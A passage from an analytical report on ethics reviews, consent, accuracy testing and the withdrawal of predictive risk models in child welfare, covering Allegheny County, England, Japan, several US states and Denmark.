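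*Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (Veale, 2019) distinguishes between voluntary and coercive uses of a score, rather than discussing the 2017 argument. Veale regards the voluntary design as ethically positive because a family can turn down an offer of help, whereas an investigation uses the power of the state against a citizen. One of the review's 20 recommendations is that the county pledge to use the model only to offer voluntary support, never to start investigations.

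This responds well to the worry that a wrong score will harm a family, but not to the privacy objection, because the county searches the family's records before the family can decline the offer.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' reply, Daro wrote that "passive consent", in which silence counts as agreement, is acceptable only if the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical. She said the county would have to explain why it was not asking parents to opt in, unless an institutional review board had already approved the approach. The county replied that running the model "commits clients to nothing" and that it had no such board. It did not explain why asking parents to opt in would be impractical, although hospital staff were already going to tell new parents about the programme.

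*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) reports that a university ethics committee in Auckland approved the developers' research. The approval covered a study of past records, not the county's use of the model on new families.

Daro also pointed out that few of the variables described a family's present difficulties. The county agreed, and added that it had "specifically focused on not making poverty a factor". But the developers' published list of variables includes whether private insurance paid for the birth, whether the mother had lived in public housing and whether she had received food through a federal programme for low-income mothers.

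The reviews had some effect. Veale objected that families could enter the most intensive service only through the model, which would exclude those with little recorded history and those who did not want the county to use their data. The county replied that it was developing a way for hospitals, doctors and community agencies to refer families, and the programme allowed such referrals when it started. This is one of the better-documented effects of an ethics review in Allegheny, because Veale's draft records the earlier plan. The county also had a separate reason to accept direct referrals from hospitals, because these had worked well in a smaller emergency version of the programme during the pandemic.

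The county was less willing to make binding commitments. Veale wanted a public, legally binding pledge that outsiders could enforce, to prevent a later administration from quietly using the scores for investigations. The county referred the idea to a Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms. Veale also advised deleting scores once they had no operational use. The county agreed to keep them out of the system that service providers use, but decided to store them permanently for research and validation.

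### Opting out

Under the procedure at launch, hospital staff told parents about the programme and how to opt out. The county then sent a postcard, and parents had 20 days to respond online or by phone. If they missed the deadline, the county scored them, though they could still refuse any service it offered.

NCCPR (2019), the advocacy group that had criticised Dare and Gambrill's review, objected that, in an earlier description of this process, parents would receive only one postcard. It also objected that the county had not explained how long parents had to respond or whether it would erase a score if they opted out late. The 2020 procedure added a conversation in the hospital and a deadline, but the county still did not promise to erase scores. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted either addition.

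NCCPR (2022) later argued that the opt-out failed to meet the conditions in Daro's ethics review for the county. That is a fair reading, at least on whether asking for consent would be impractical. The group also asked about a missing third review, because Veale had described his report as one of three perspectives. The department's director, Erin Dalton, replied that there had been only two ethics reviews and that Veale may have meant a separate review of the methodology.

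Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) reports that no family had objected to being contacted, but does not give the number that opted out of scoring. Daro had noted that aggregate figures could help show whether the parents who opted out had more of the common risk factors. Without even a total, nobody can tell whether most parents accepted the scoring or missed a postcard in the weeks after a birth.

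### How separate the programme is from investigations

The county promised never to use Hello Baby scores to decide whether to investigate a family, and to withhold the scores from child-welfare staff. This promise does not cover all the effects of a score.

Allegheny County DHS's *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020) describes when child welfare and Hello Baby contact each other. If someone reports a family receiving Priority services, the child-welfare caseworker can see in the county's records that the family receives them, and will ask the Hello Baby team for relevant information. The policy requires the family's consent for routine cooperation between the teams, but does not mention consent for this request. Healthy Start's staff, like many other professionals, must also report any abuse or neglect they suspect.

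A caseworker could therefore guess that a family in the Priority tier had a high score. The county acknowledged this in its reply to Veale, but argued that the guess would be unreliable because families could also enter the tier by referral. The county told Daro that Healthy Start's staff would not know whether the model or a community partner had referred a family, but according to the developers' report from the same month, the case system would flag referrals from the model.

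Daro worried that workers who knew more about a family's history would be more likely to report it. The county replied, citing a 2017 study, that any such effect was trivial, and it promised to train staff to distinguish neglect from poverty. Veale had made a more useful request, that the county monitor whether scored families went on to have more reports and more data collected about them.

### Uptake and results

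Most families who are eligible for extra help do not take it. From September 2020 to June 2023, the county identified 6,218 of 30,682 newborns for one of the two higher tiers, and 2,355 of their families enrolled. Uptake rose from 24% to 37% of referrals after a central team took over outreach. Staff thought offers of nappies and formula persuaded the most parents.

*Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports on an implementation study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, that included interviews with 81 people involved in the programme and focus groups with 40 parents. By 2023, outreach staff had reached 79% of Priority families, 41% of those reached had enrolled, and 36% of those enrolled had used services. So of every 100 Priority families, about 32 enrolled and 12 used services. The low numbers suggest that families really are free to refuse. They also mean that the county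 scores and contacts many families for each one it helps.

The 2019 plan was to test the programme with a randomised trial. Each year 240 high-scoring families would receive the targeted offer and 110 would not. Veale compared this to the study that New Zealand's minister had stopped. He suggested using families at other hospitals for comparison, or letting control-group families qualify through a separate clinical assessment. The county did not run the trial. It said in 2020 that it wanted a rigorous evaluation that still let it serve as many families as its resources allowed.

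The evaluators instead compared children born after the launch with those born earlier. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, found fewer investigations and fewer substantiated investigations, but no significant change in foster placements. All three work at Chapin Hall, where Daro also worked. The result is encouraging, but the programme started during the pandemic and the county changed other services in the same years, so the comparison cannot easily separate the programme's effect from the effects of those changes. The evaluators say the improvement would have to last before they could make a stronger causal claim.

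The lack of an effect on placements matters because the model predicts placement. Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) nevertheless lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives it credits with recent progress in reducing placements. It cites the evaluation's findings on investigations but not its finding on placements.

### Whether families should see their scores

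Allegheny does not give families their scores from either model. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's, planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool. A manager there said that withholding the score would be unethical and that sharing it would reduce the imbalance of power between families and the agency. No public account appears to confirm that any family received a score.

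The manager's argument is strong for a hotline tool. Some of Allegheny's live scores were wrong because of a software fault, and parents who could see a score and the facts behind it might notice that the county had confused them with someone else. The score alone would be less useful, and a parent could easily misread a 20 to mean that the agency will certainly remove the child.

Veale recommended something between secrecy and full disclosure. Families could ask for a simple explanation of why the county had offered them a service, and could see the data it had used. But Veale warned against relying on explanations, because a woman who has just given birth is badly placed to check a statistical model. He recommended that the county also open its models to researchers and journalists. The county replied that it was testing ways to explain the programme and building a website where people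 could see their own service records. It did not commit to explaining individual scores.

### Changes that came from families

Families' views most clearly affected how staff approach parents. Daro had asked the county to tell families how it had selected them. In reply, the county cited Brown and colleagues' finding that people would rather hear about their strengths than their risks, and quoted a participant who called the tool "the 'why' to approach a family not the 'way'". It said it would test its scripts with this in mind. Following this preference can make the selection less transparent, because a parent who hears only about support may never learn that a model ranked her family.

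It is harder to tell whether consultation led the developers to leave race out of the Hello Baby model. Vaithianathan and her co-authors write that they excluded race because community members immediately raised concerns about bias. They add that race did not improve the predictions. The developers therefore had little reason to keep it even without the community's concerns.

Feedback may also have widened the Priority tier. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, summarising a federal profile of the programme by DeCoursey, Glenn and colleagues (2024), reports that at first only families with a score of 20 qualified. The county later added those with a score of 19, after data analysis and community feedback. The account does not separate the two causes or identify who gave the feedback. Parents gained a regular forum, the Hello Baby Family Council, only in August 2023, almost three years after the launch.

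The county recorded but refused a request from some community members that Healthy Start's staff meet a family and hear its story before looking at its records. The county, Healthy Start and the organisation training the staff decided that workers would do better with the background information first. *Community Engagement*, published the same month, states that the county incorporated "all input" into the programme.

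## England and Japan: performance trials before use

Allegheny County asked families about its models but never said what answer would make it stop. Organisations in England and Japan tested models on past cases before wide use and changed their plans because the results were poor. In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research organisation, reported that none of its models had reached a standard it had set beforehand. Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed a national tool after senior staff doubted its scores in 62 of 100 cases. New Zealand's cancelled newborn study would have required officials to watch children at risk without acting, but the English and Japanese tests avoided this by using old records.

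### The English ethics review

Local councils run children's social care in England. They must help children in need and investigate when a child may be suffering significant harm. In February 2019, What Works announced a trial of machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data. The trial would use case notes and outcome records from councils that signed up. What Works wanted to know whether predictive tools "are effective, ethical and acceptable", according to Professional Social Work's *Plan to trial 'big data' analytics in social care sparks ethics debate* (2019).

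What Works built the models itself and asked outsiders to review the ethics. The Rees Centre, a research group at the University of Oxford, carried out the review with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The Department for Education paid for the review. The Rees Centre's *New project announced* describes it as accompanying the technical work.

In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) had to determine whether using machine learning in this field was ethical and, if so, how and under what circumstances. They reviewed the literature and combined the ethical codes of social work with those for AI. In July 2019 they held a roundtable with 31 people from government, councils, universities, charities and companies. In December the charity Family Rights Group helped them meet 10 family members with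 experience of children's social care.

The families helped revise the draft recommendations, a more direct role in the review than Allegheny's documents show for families there. But the workshop took place only a month before the report's date, and ten people cannot represent everyone councils might score. Participants at both events pointed out that councils hold little data on "the rich". A model trained on council records may therefore miss children in danger in wealthier homes.

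The reviewers asked separately whether councils should use such models at all and whether they could use them well. They named three conditions that might make even a well-built model unjustifiable: public austerity, a council or workforce that was not ready, and existing cycles of poverty and discrimination. For instance, a council short of money might use scores to ration help.

The reviewers wanted councils that went ahead to have representative, relevant, recent and accurate data, careful design, thorough testing and enough training for staff. A council's use of a model was justifiable only if it met all these requirements. But the reviewers described themselves as "purposefully agnostic" about whether anyone could meet them in practice.

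They made eight recommendations, including a national mandate for responsible design and a requirement to involve families, with their consent, when councils design or buy models. They also suggested that where predictors of risk closely follow unjust social conditions, researchers could instead use the data to study why families come to need social care, or to try to predict improvements in family life. One council's social workers had already asked for something similar, because their tool listed a family's risks but not its strengths.

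The Rees Centre's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children's social care* summarises the review's position as cautious, with substantial reasons for concern that only care and transparency could reduce. Leslie and colleagues asked a more basic question than Dare and Gambrill had in Allegheny, but their review was harder to act on because it assessed a technology rather than a particular tool and left each case to the people involved. A council could use the review as a list of things to do or as grounds for refusal, depending on whether it wanted a model.

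### Eight predictions and a 65% pass mark

What Works spent 18 months on the technical trial with four councils, one each in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East. The councils supplied three to seven years of data. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), each prediction was about whether a case would become more serious after a point where a social worker would decide whether to intervene and how far.

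Four of the eight outcomes concerned a child protection plan, the formal plan a council makes for a child at risk of significant harm. Two concerned cases that came back after the council had decided to take no further action. One was referral to statutory services after a family had successfully used early help, and the last was entry into care within a year of an assessment.

The team built four versions of the model for each outcome, 32 in all. This let it test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well a model did when it could learn only from earlier cases, as it would in real use.

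Before seeing the results, the team set a pass mark of 65% precision. Precision is the share of flagged children for whom the predicted outcome occurs, so at 65% about one flag in three is a false positive. The team would recommend a higher standard for real use.

No model passed, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. If 100 of a council's cases were going to become more serious, a model with these averages would flag 20 of them, miss 80, and wrongly flag about 30 other cases. A social worker might take the absence of a flag as a reason not to intervene.

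Adding text improved some predictions and worsened others. This surprised Michael Sanders, the executive director of What Works and a co-author of the trial, who had found a large benefit from text in an earlier study of one borough. He thought text was especially likely to go out of date as staff left and councils changed their computer systems and ways of working. In January, Leslie and colleagues had similarly warned that a model trained on old decisions can become wrong even if families haven't changed, because councils change their thresholds for offering help after inspections and as demand, budgets and government policy change.

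The researchers asked councils already testing predictive tools to be open about the tools' limits, and concluded that the sector should use these techniques "responsibly if at all". Sanders said it was time "to stop and reflect". He wanted anyone who claimed that prediction worked to publish the evidence, and suggested that central government or the councils' national bodies police the use of prediction until then.

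What Works also polled 129 social workers. Only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families who might benefit from early help, and 34% thought social workers should not use predictive tools at all.

### Why What Works turned against prediction

The poor predictions seem to have decided the matter. Sanders already knew the ethics review's arguments when he wrote its foreword in January 2020. He wrote then that enthusiasts and sceptics were both right, and that there was little doubt the tools could help professionals if used well. Eight months later he told Community Care that the data from the four councils showed prediction was "not working", and said his views had changed with the evidence. The ethics review may have made What Works more willing to publish a blunt conclusion, but it had not settled whether anyone could build a good enough model. In the trial, the models for these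 four councils were not good enough.

What Works could not order councils to stop using prediction tools. The best-known English withdrawal came before either the ethics review or the trial was published. In late 2019, the London borough of Hackney ended its Early Help Profiling System, which it had commissioned from the company Xantura, because the system had not brought the expected benefits.

In response to the trial, the Department for Education said it expected more councils to use machine learning or AI in the coming years. Jenny Coles, president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, noted that the trial had not tested whether machine learning could ever work, and thought the technology might be worth exploring further for early help. Claudia Megele, who chaired a national network of senior social workers, wanted councils to automate time-consuming tasks instead, such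 as compiling a family's history or sending court orders to the right agency.

The government now supports councils in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. In response, *Predictive AI in children's social care*, by the family-law barrister Baljinder Bath, argues for a pause before going further.

### Japan's tool for temporary protection

In Japan, local agencies called child guidance centres deal with reports of abuse. They can remove a child under 18 from home into "temporary protection", normally for up to two months. In fiscal 2022 they did so 29,860 times because of abuse. In March 2019 ministers decided to speed up work on an AI tool for judging which cases were urgent. *児童虐待対応における AI 利用に関する調査研究事業報告書*, a report on a national survey by AiCAN, a company that makes software for the centres, found that about half of centre staff had less than three years' experience.

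The health ministry began the project, and the new Children and Families Agency took it over. The fullest account is *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく*, a University of Osaka paper by Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) on the tool and its press coverage. The government spent about ¥1 billion from fiscal 2021 onwards. Developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. Staff would mark 91 items, such as an injury or a parent's attitude, as present or absent, and the tool would return scores from 0 to 100.

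One score was for temporary protection. The health ministry's slides on the project, *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について* (2022), explain that this score was to show how often centres had protected children with similar assessments. The proxy outcome was therefore the centres' own decisions, not harm to the child.

The slides also report a test of an earlier research model on 1,731 past cases from Mie, a prefecture in central Japan. The model agreed with the centres' decisions in 91% of cases, but the centres had protected only 249 of the children, so a model that never recommended protection would have agreed with them 86% of the time. Precision and missed cases are more useful measures. The model recommended protection for 242 children, of whom the centres had protected 165 (68% precision), and it missed 84 of the 249 children the centres had protected.

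In fiscal 2024 the agency tried the nearly finished national tool on 100 past cases with centres in ten local governments. Senior staff at the centres judged the protection score too high in 13 cases and too low in 41. In another 8, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) and other press accounts reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases. However, the test measured how often senior staff disagreed with the score, not how often the score was wrong about the danger to a child.

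Even so, the pattern of disagreement was worrying, because scores that seemed too low were three times as common as scores that seemed too high, and some serious cases had very low scores. The tool's design probably explains part of this. Staff could record that a child had an injury but not how bad it was, so a small bruise and a severe beating could be recorded the same way. An agency official told reporters that the list of items also left out important signs such as weight loss. But staff already found 91 items too many, and outside experts thought adding more was unrealistic.

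In December 2024 the agency announced the postponement in a paper for its advisory committee on preventing child abuse. The agency thought centres were unlikely to use the tool if it were released nationally, and that the scores could lead staff to make wrong decisions. It was unwilling to accept that risk when a child's life might depend on the decision. The postponement became widely known in March 2025, when the Yomiuri newspaper reported it.

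The agency still planned a later version of the AI that would learn from written descriptions instead of a long list of items, and it budgeted for software to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls. Kishimoto and Kudo described these plans as still current in September 2025. The agency does not appear to have released a new tool for protection decisions since then.

### How a pass mark gives a review force

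| Test | What counted as correct | Pass mark set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Works, four English councils | The case later became more serious | 65% precision | About 40% precision; four in five children at risk missed |
| Research model, Mie | The centre had protected the child | None reported | 68% precision; one in three protected children missed |
| National tool, Japan | Senior staff thought the score reasonable | None reported | Staff doubted 62 of 100 scores |

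Organisations find it hard to stop a project after spending money on it. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that this is especially true of Japanese government, where officials tend to assume that policy does not fail and a cancellation can damage a career. They want agencies to decide in advance what result would end a project and to plan how they would withdraw. Japan's agency postponed its tool without a published pass mark, but 62 of 100 scores were doubtful, which was hard to dispute. If the number had been 30, supporters and critics could have disagreed about whether the tool was promising or dangerous.

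A pass mark also prevents an organisation from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. The Mie model looks excellent when judged by agreement, at 91%, but much less so when judged by the share of protected children it missed. What Works had 32 models, enough that one or two might do well by luck, and it could easily have published the best and called the rest early attempts. It had built the models itself, and its director had reason to expect good results, so committing to a pass mark limited its freedom to explain away failure.

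The 65% pass mark still needs a justification. Let *B* be the good done by flagging a child correctly, *C* the harm done by flagging one wrongly, and *p* the share of flags that are correct (the precision). Flagging the whole group does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). A pass mark of 65% is the break-even point if a wrong flag does nearly twice as much harm as a correct flag does good (0.65 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.9). That ratio may be reasonable for a compulsory investigation. For a voluntary offer of help, wrong flags may do much less harm, so a lower pass mark could be enough.

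Other child-welfare models would also have failed the English test, including Allegheny's for the top fifth of scores and New Zealand's for the top tenth. Precision depends on the base rate and the threshold as well as on how well a model ranks cases, so the English models may have ranked cases just as well. But they missed far more of the children at risk than Allegheny's model did when it flagged a quarter of all reports. A model can pass a test of precision alone by flagging only the few most obvious cases, so a fuller test would also limit how many at-risk children a model may miss.

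An ethics review could have helped the technical trial most in setting the pass mark. Where to set it is a moral question, and the families and social workers whom Leslie and colleagues consulted could have discussed it. The pass mark would then have had a public justification, and the ethics review would have had a result that could count against the models.

### What accuracy leaves unsettled

An accuracy test does not show whether a model will improve decisions. Staff may ignore an accurate model or already know what its scores show, and a model that fails the test can still be useful if a score prompts staff to look more closely at a family's history, as may have happened in Colorado. A fixed pass mark also does not show how a model compares with social workers, who may miss as many children.

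A child's death in Mie prefecture shows how much depends on the way staff use a score. Mie had been using its own AI system, which AiCAN supplies, since July 2020. In February 2022 a nursery reported suspected abuse of a young girl, and the child guidance centre decided against protection because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The next day the system gave a score of 39%, meaning that centres had protected 39% of similar children in the past. Nobody updated the score for more than a year. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother.

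News reports implied that the centre had left her at home because of the 39% score. Kishimoto and Kudo reconstruct the events and conclude that AI had become a scapegoat for a human decision. The prefecture's inquiry found that staff had hardly used the score, and it recommended improving the use of AI rather than reducing it. The centre's director said the figure had seemed about right at the time. Even an accurate score could not have protected the girl if staff saw it only after deciding and then left it unchanged.

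The Mie and national scores are also open to label bias, because both reflect what centres did in the past. Senior staff's opinions are a different standard but not an independent one, because the same profession made the earlier decisions. Those opinions are still a sensible test of a tool meant to give new staff the benefit of experience.

Accuracy also has no bearing on whether a council may use a family's records without consent, or whether a flagged family will get good help. A pilot on live cases, such as the one Amsterdam later ran for a welfare-fraud model, can show how a tool affects decisions, but it cannot settle whether consent is needed.

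### Whether better data would have saved the models

Supporters of prediction can reply that these models had too little good data to perform well. Experts told Japanese reporters that 5,000 records were too few for such varied cases, and Megele said English councils' data often lacked the depth and structure that prediction needs.

The number of records is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Japan. The researchers who developed Mie's system had only about 6,000, and the research model tested on Mie's data matched the centres' decisions fairly well. Consistency may matter more, because the national survey found that centres carried out risk assessments at different stages of a case, and only about one in ten of those using them took steps to keep staff's ratings consistent. A tick against the same item could therefore mean different things in different places. Over 90% of the centres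 that replied did not analyse their own work data, and Kishimoto and Kudo ask whether the government should have dealt with that before building an AI tool.

The test was also small, but large enough to support a postponement. If the 100 cases were a random sample, the true share of doubtful scores would probably be between 52% and 72%, and even 52% is far too high for a national release.

More data may be hard to get, and it may not help much, because some of what determines a family's future is not in any record when the call comes in. In England, adding the text of social workers' reports did not consistently improve predictions, and older records are less useful if councils have since changed how they work. Allegheny's developers had about fifteen times as many records as Japan's, and most of the families their model rated highest risk still did not have a child removed.

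Newer technology strengthens the reply in one respect. Japan's tool, designed in 2021, and the English models all predate the common use of language models that can read a case file. A modern system might record how bad an injury is without asking staff to fill in another form. That is a good reason to repeat the tests with new models, but it would not have justified using the old ones in the meantime, because staff would have been making decisions about real children with the scores the old models produced.

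## Illinois, Los Angeles, Oregon and Denmark: why other tools were withdrawn

What Works set a pass mark before trying a prediction tool in England, but few agencies have done the same. Illinois and Los Angeles County gave up tools because the predictions were poor. Oregon replaced its tool amid concern about race, and two Danish projects stopped after public controversy. No ethics review led to any of these withdrawals.

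### Illinois: alarming scores and missed deaths

In 2015 George Sheldon took over the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services after a series of child deaths. A scoring programme called Rapid Safety Feedback was central to the reforms he promised, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit that runs child-welfare services, had developed it in the state's Hillsborough County. In Illinois, Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, scored each child named in an allegation from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or serious injury.

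The programme gave 4,100 children a "90 percent" probability and failed to flag some children who died, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'*. If 90% had been a true probability, about 3,700 of those children would have died or suffered serious injury, which is hard to believe. Eckerd says the programme applies patterns from past deaths and severe maltreatment to current cases. A score of 90 may therefore have measured how closely a case resembled those earlier ones, but a caseworker could easily have read it as a forecast.

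Beverly Walker, Sheldon's successor, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. Eckerd Connects defended the model, saying that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. The department was planning to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, so both sides apparently saw a problem with the records.

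No ethics review or test on past Illinois cases appears in the public accounts of the programme. Such a test would probably have revealed the faulty records and implausible scores before caseworkers saw them. The state also had a reason to seek independent advice. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes an earlier Tribune story reporting that Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida before his department gave it the contract. Better records might not have made the tool effective, since *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* cites a later study in which Rapid Safety Feedback did not reduce further maltreatment.

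### Los Angeles: 171 correct warnings and 3,829 false ones

Los Angeles County discovered its tool's weakness during a pilot. Its child-welfare department hired the software company SAS to build AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which scored how likely a tragic outcome was for children already in contact with the department. LAist reported that those involved were still working out the ethics of such models at the time.

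The pilot ended in October 2014. Michael Nash, a retired judge who led the county's Office of Child Protection, reported the results to the county's elected supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017). AURA had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829, so only about 4% of its warnings were right. Nash thought so many false alarms could overwhelm the agency. He also objected that SAS kept its method secret, so nobody could see how a variable affected a child's score. The department had already dropped the project by the time of his report.

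NCCPR's *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) calls the result a "95 percent false positive rate". That is the share of flagged children whom AURA flagged wrongly. Statisticians use "false positive rate" for the share of unharmed children whom a model flags. That rate would have been much lower, at about 4% if AURA had scored 93,000 children, the number reported to the county in 2025. An agency planning its staff's work needs the 95% figure, because it has to respond to every flag.

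Secrecy alone cannot explain why the county gave up AURA. Los Angeles kept using Structured Decision Making, a set of checklists common to all 58 California counties, although Nash noted that their weights were also proprietary. He had written his report because an 11-year-old boy had died in August 2016, allegedly from abuse or neglect by his mother. Structured Decision Making had rated the family as high risk in four investigations during the boy's life. The agency already had a warning, and the open question was how it should have responded.

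Nash recommended that, before adopting another model, the county decide what to predict and how staff would use the result, involve the community, make the design transparent and arrange independent evaluations. In August 2021 the county launched a new model in three offices. Los Angeles County DCFS announced in *DCFS Shares Risk Stratification Pilot Insights, Data Online* (2022) that the public could see data from the pilot.

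The new model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, which is far more common than a death. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of children in the top tenth of scores later entered foster care. The county scores families only after deciding to investigate them, and it supervises the investigation more closely if a family with a child aged ten or under gets a top score. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who also built Allegheny's tool, report 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths after these investigations than after similar ones in other offices.

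By June 2026 the county had chosen the last of its offices to join. In July 2025 three offices also began using low scores to find investigations that staff might be able to close early. Staff in all three said the model sometimes picked out neglect reports that needed an investigation, because a family with little recorded history gets a low score. A wrong low score has more serious consequences here than in the original pilot, where a family without a flag still received an ordinary investigation.

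### Oregon: a correction for race, then a replacement

Oregon's hotline workers began using the Safety at Screening Tool in 2018 to predict the risk that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of a future investigation. The state took the idea from Allegheny but used only its own child-welfare records and added a "fairness correction" to address racial bias, according to the Associated Press' *Oregon drops tool that used a child abuse algorithm*.

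Such corrections typically adjust scores until some measure of error is equal across racial groups. They usually cannot equalise every measure at once if the recorded outcome is more common in one group than another. They also leave label bias in place, because they measure error against the proxy outcome.

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had long worried about his state's algorithms, then asked Oregon's Department of Human Services about racial bias. On 19 May the department told staff that, after "extensive analysis", it would stop using its own tool at the end of June to reduce disparities in investigations. A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, declined to discuss any disparities behind the decision.

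The timing suggests that the press report and the senator's questions had some influence. But Sunderland said officials had long been considering changing how they investigated families, and the old tool could not work with the new process. Oregon chose Structured Decision Making, the same approach Los Angeles had kept. The earlier press report was about another state's tool, and the department did not say whether Oregon's own correction had failed. No outside ethics review from before the launch appears in the public accounts.

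### Gladsaxe: a score for families nobody had reported

In 2017 the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe proposed to find children at risk before anyone reported them, as New Zealand had planned to do. It would combine records from several welfare departments and assign points for risk factors. According to AlgorithmWatch, a parent's mental-health problems counted for 3,000 points, a missed medical appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. A caseworker would then offer help, which the family could refuse.

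Ratner and Schrøder's *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* examines all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection. Officials in the municipality of Gladsaxe argued that their design protected privacy because only a computer would see most families' data. But the law required citizens' consent before Gladsaxe could merge their records, so the municipality asked the Ministry of the Interior for an exemption. The ministry refused because it liked the idea and wanted to change the law for every municipality instead.

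In March 2018 the Danish government included the idea in a plan to combat what it called "ghettos". It wanted to use the algorithm to find minority children whose parents had ties to countries where violence in child-rearing is legal. Newspapers wrote about surveillance of families, several parties withdrew their support, and Gladsaxe got neither an exemption nor a new law. *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (Kristensen, 2022) also lists concern for citizens' trust among the reasons the project was closed.

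AlgorithmWatch reports that Gladsaxe kept working on the algorithm until data-protection authorities refused permission in 2019, while Ratner and Schrøder say the project ended because it had earlier lost political support. In both accounts, Gladsaxe never had permission to merge the data.

Allegheny's Hello Baby works in a similar way, but the county already held linked records and could use them without new legislation. Gladsaxe needed a new law at a time when ministers had tied its idea to the policing of ethnic minorities.

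### The Danish tool that scored teenagers above abused infants

Around the same time, a team of Danish researchers built Decision Support, which scored children from 1 to 10 after someone reported a concern. In October 2018 the team published its own ethics report, which judged a test on real cases "ethically sound". The state attorney also approved the tool as lawful. Between November 2018 and February 2019, social workers in two municipalities tried it on 208 cases without telling the families or letting them opt out.

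For *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the formula through a freedom-of-information request, but the developers declined to show them the code or the evaluation results. The formula adds up nine weighted facts about the child, and age has the largest weight. Each year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score, so 17 years add about 0.19, roughly the same as a report of physical or sexual abuse. A 17-year-old with no recorded history and a one-year-old reported as a victim of abuse therefore both score 8.

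| Imaginary child | What the authorities know | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old | No reports | 8 |
| 12-year-old | One report, for example for skipping school | 7 |
| Newborn | One report that the parents misuse drugs or alcohol | 6 |

In the pilot, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect scored 1. The formula produces that score only if every entry except age is zero, so the tool cannot have counted the report that prompted the assessment. If it treated older children the same way, a 17-year-old reported for neglect for the first time would have scored 8. This weakens the possible defence that nobody would run the tool on a teenager without a report.

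The social worker had rated the two-year-old 9 and kept that rating. Another social worker, who had rated a 16-year-old 4 after a report of a crime, raised the rating to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Social workers changed their ratings in 21% of cases after seeing the score.

Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home. The training data left out children nobody had reported, so the model had no large group of safe teenagers to learn from. The proxy outcome probably made the problem worse, because it included a later report that the child had committed a crime. It also included preventive services, which can be as mild as practical help for the family.

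Some of the audit's other criticisms matter less. The formula lowers the score for a placement in the past year but raises it for one in the past five years, which is inconsistent. But the weight for the past year is almost zero, so it hardly affects any child's score. The developers also standardised the variables before separating the training data from the test data, a milder form of the mistake Allegheny's developers made. With about 120,000 reports, the effect was probably tiny.

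The audit came too late to cause the tool's withdrawal. A magazine had already found the age bias with a science student's help, during a controversy in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 a legal scholar argued that officials must decide separately for each child which information they need, and that they cannot do this if a formula always uses the same data. The state attorney reaffirmed the approval in March 2022. An annex to the project's impact assessment, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Bilag C til konsekvensanalysen Mitigerende foranstaltninger*, rated the remaining risk to families as low to medium if the team carried out its safeguards.

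The project manager told Ratner and Schrøder that the team would not continue while there was any legal doubt, and that it expected more criticism if it did. The team limited further tests to workshops with invented cases. The most serious fault would have been easy to find before the pilot by running the formula on a few invented children of different ages, as the auditors later did.

The two controversies also influenced other Danish municipalities. Two that began work in 2019 built tools that only sorted incoming reports by email, to avoid looking like Gladsaxe. One of them showed caseworkers the results only after they had decided which reports to handle first. The other closed its tool after a new manager asked what it cost.

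### Reasons for cancelling 61 public-sector systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news stories, government documents and websites during 2020. They studied 12 of the systems in detail, including those in Illinois and Gladsaxe.

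| Reason recorded | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
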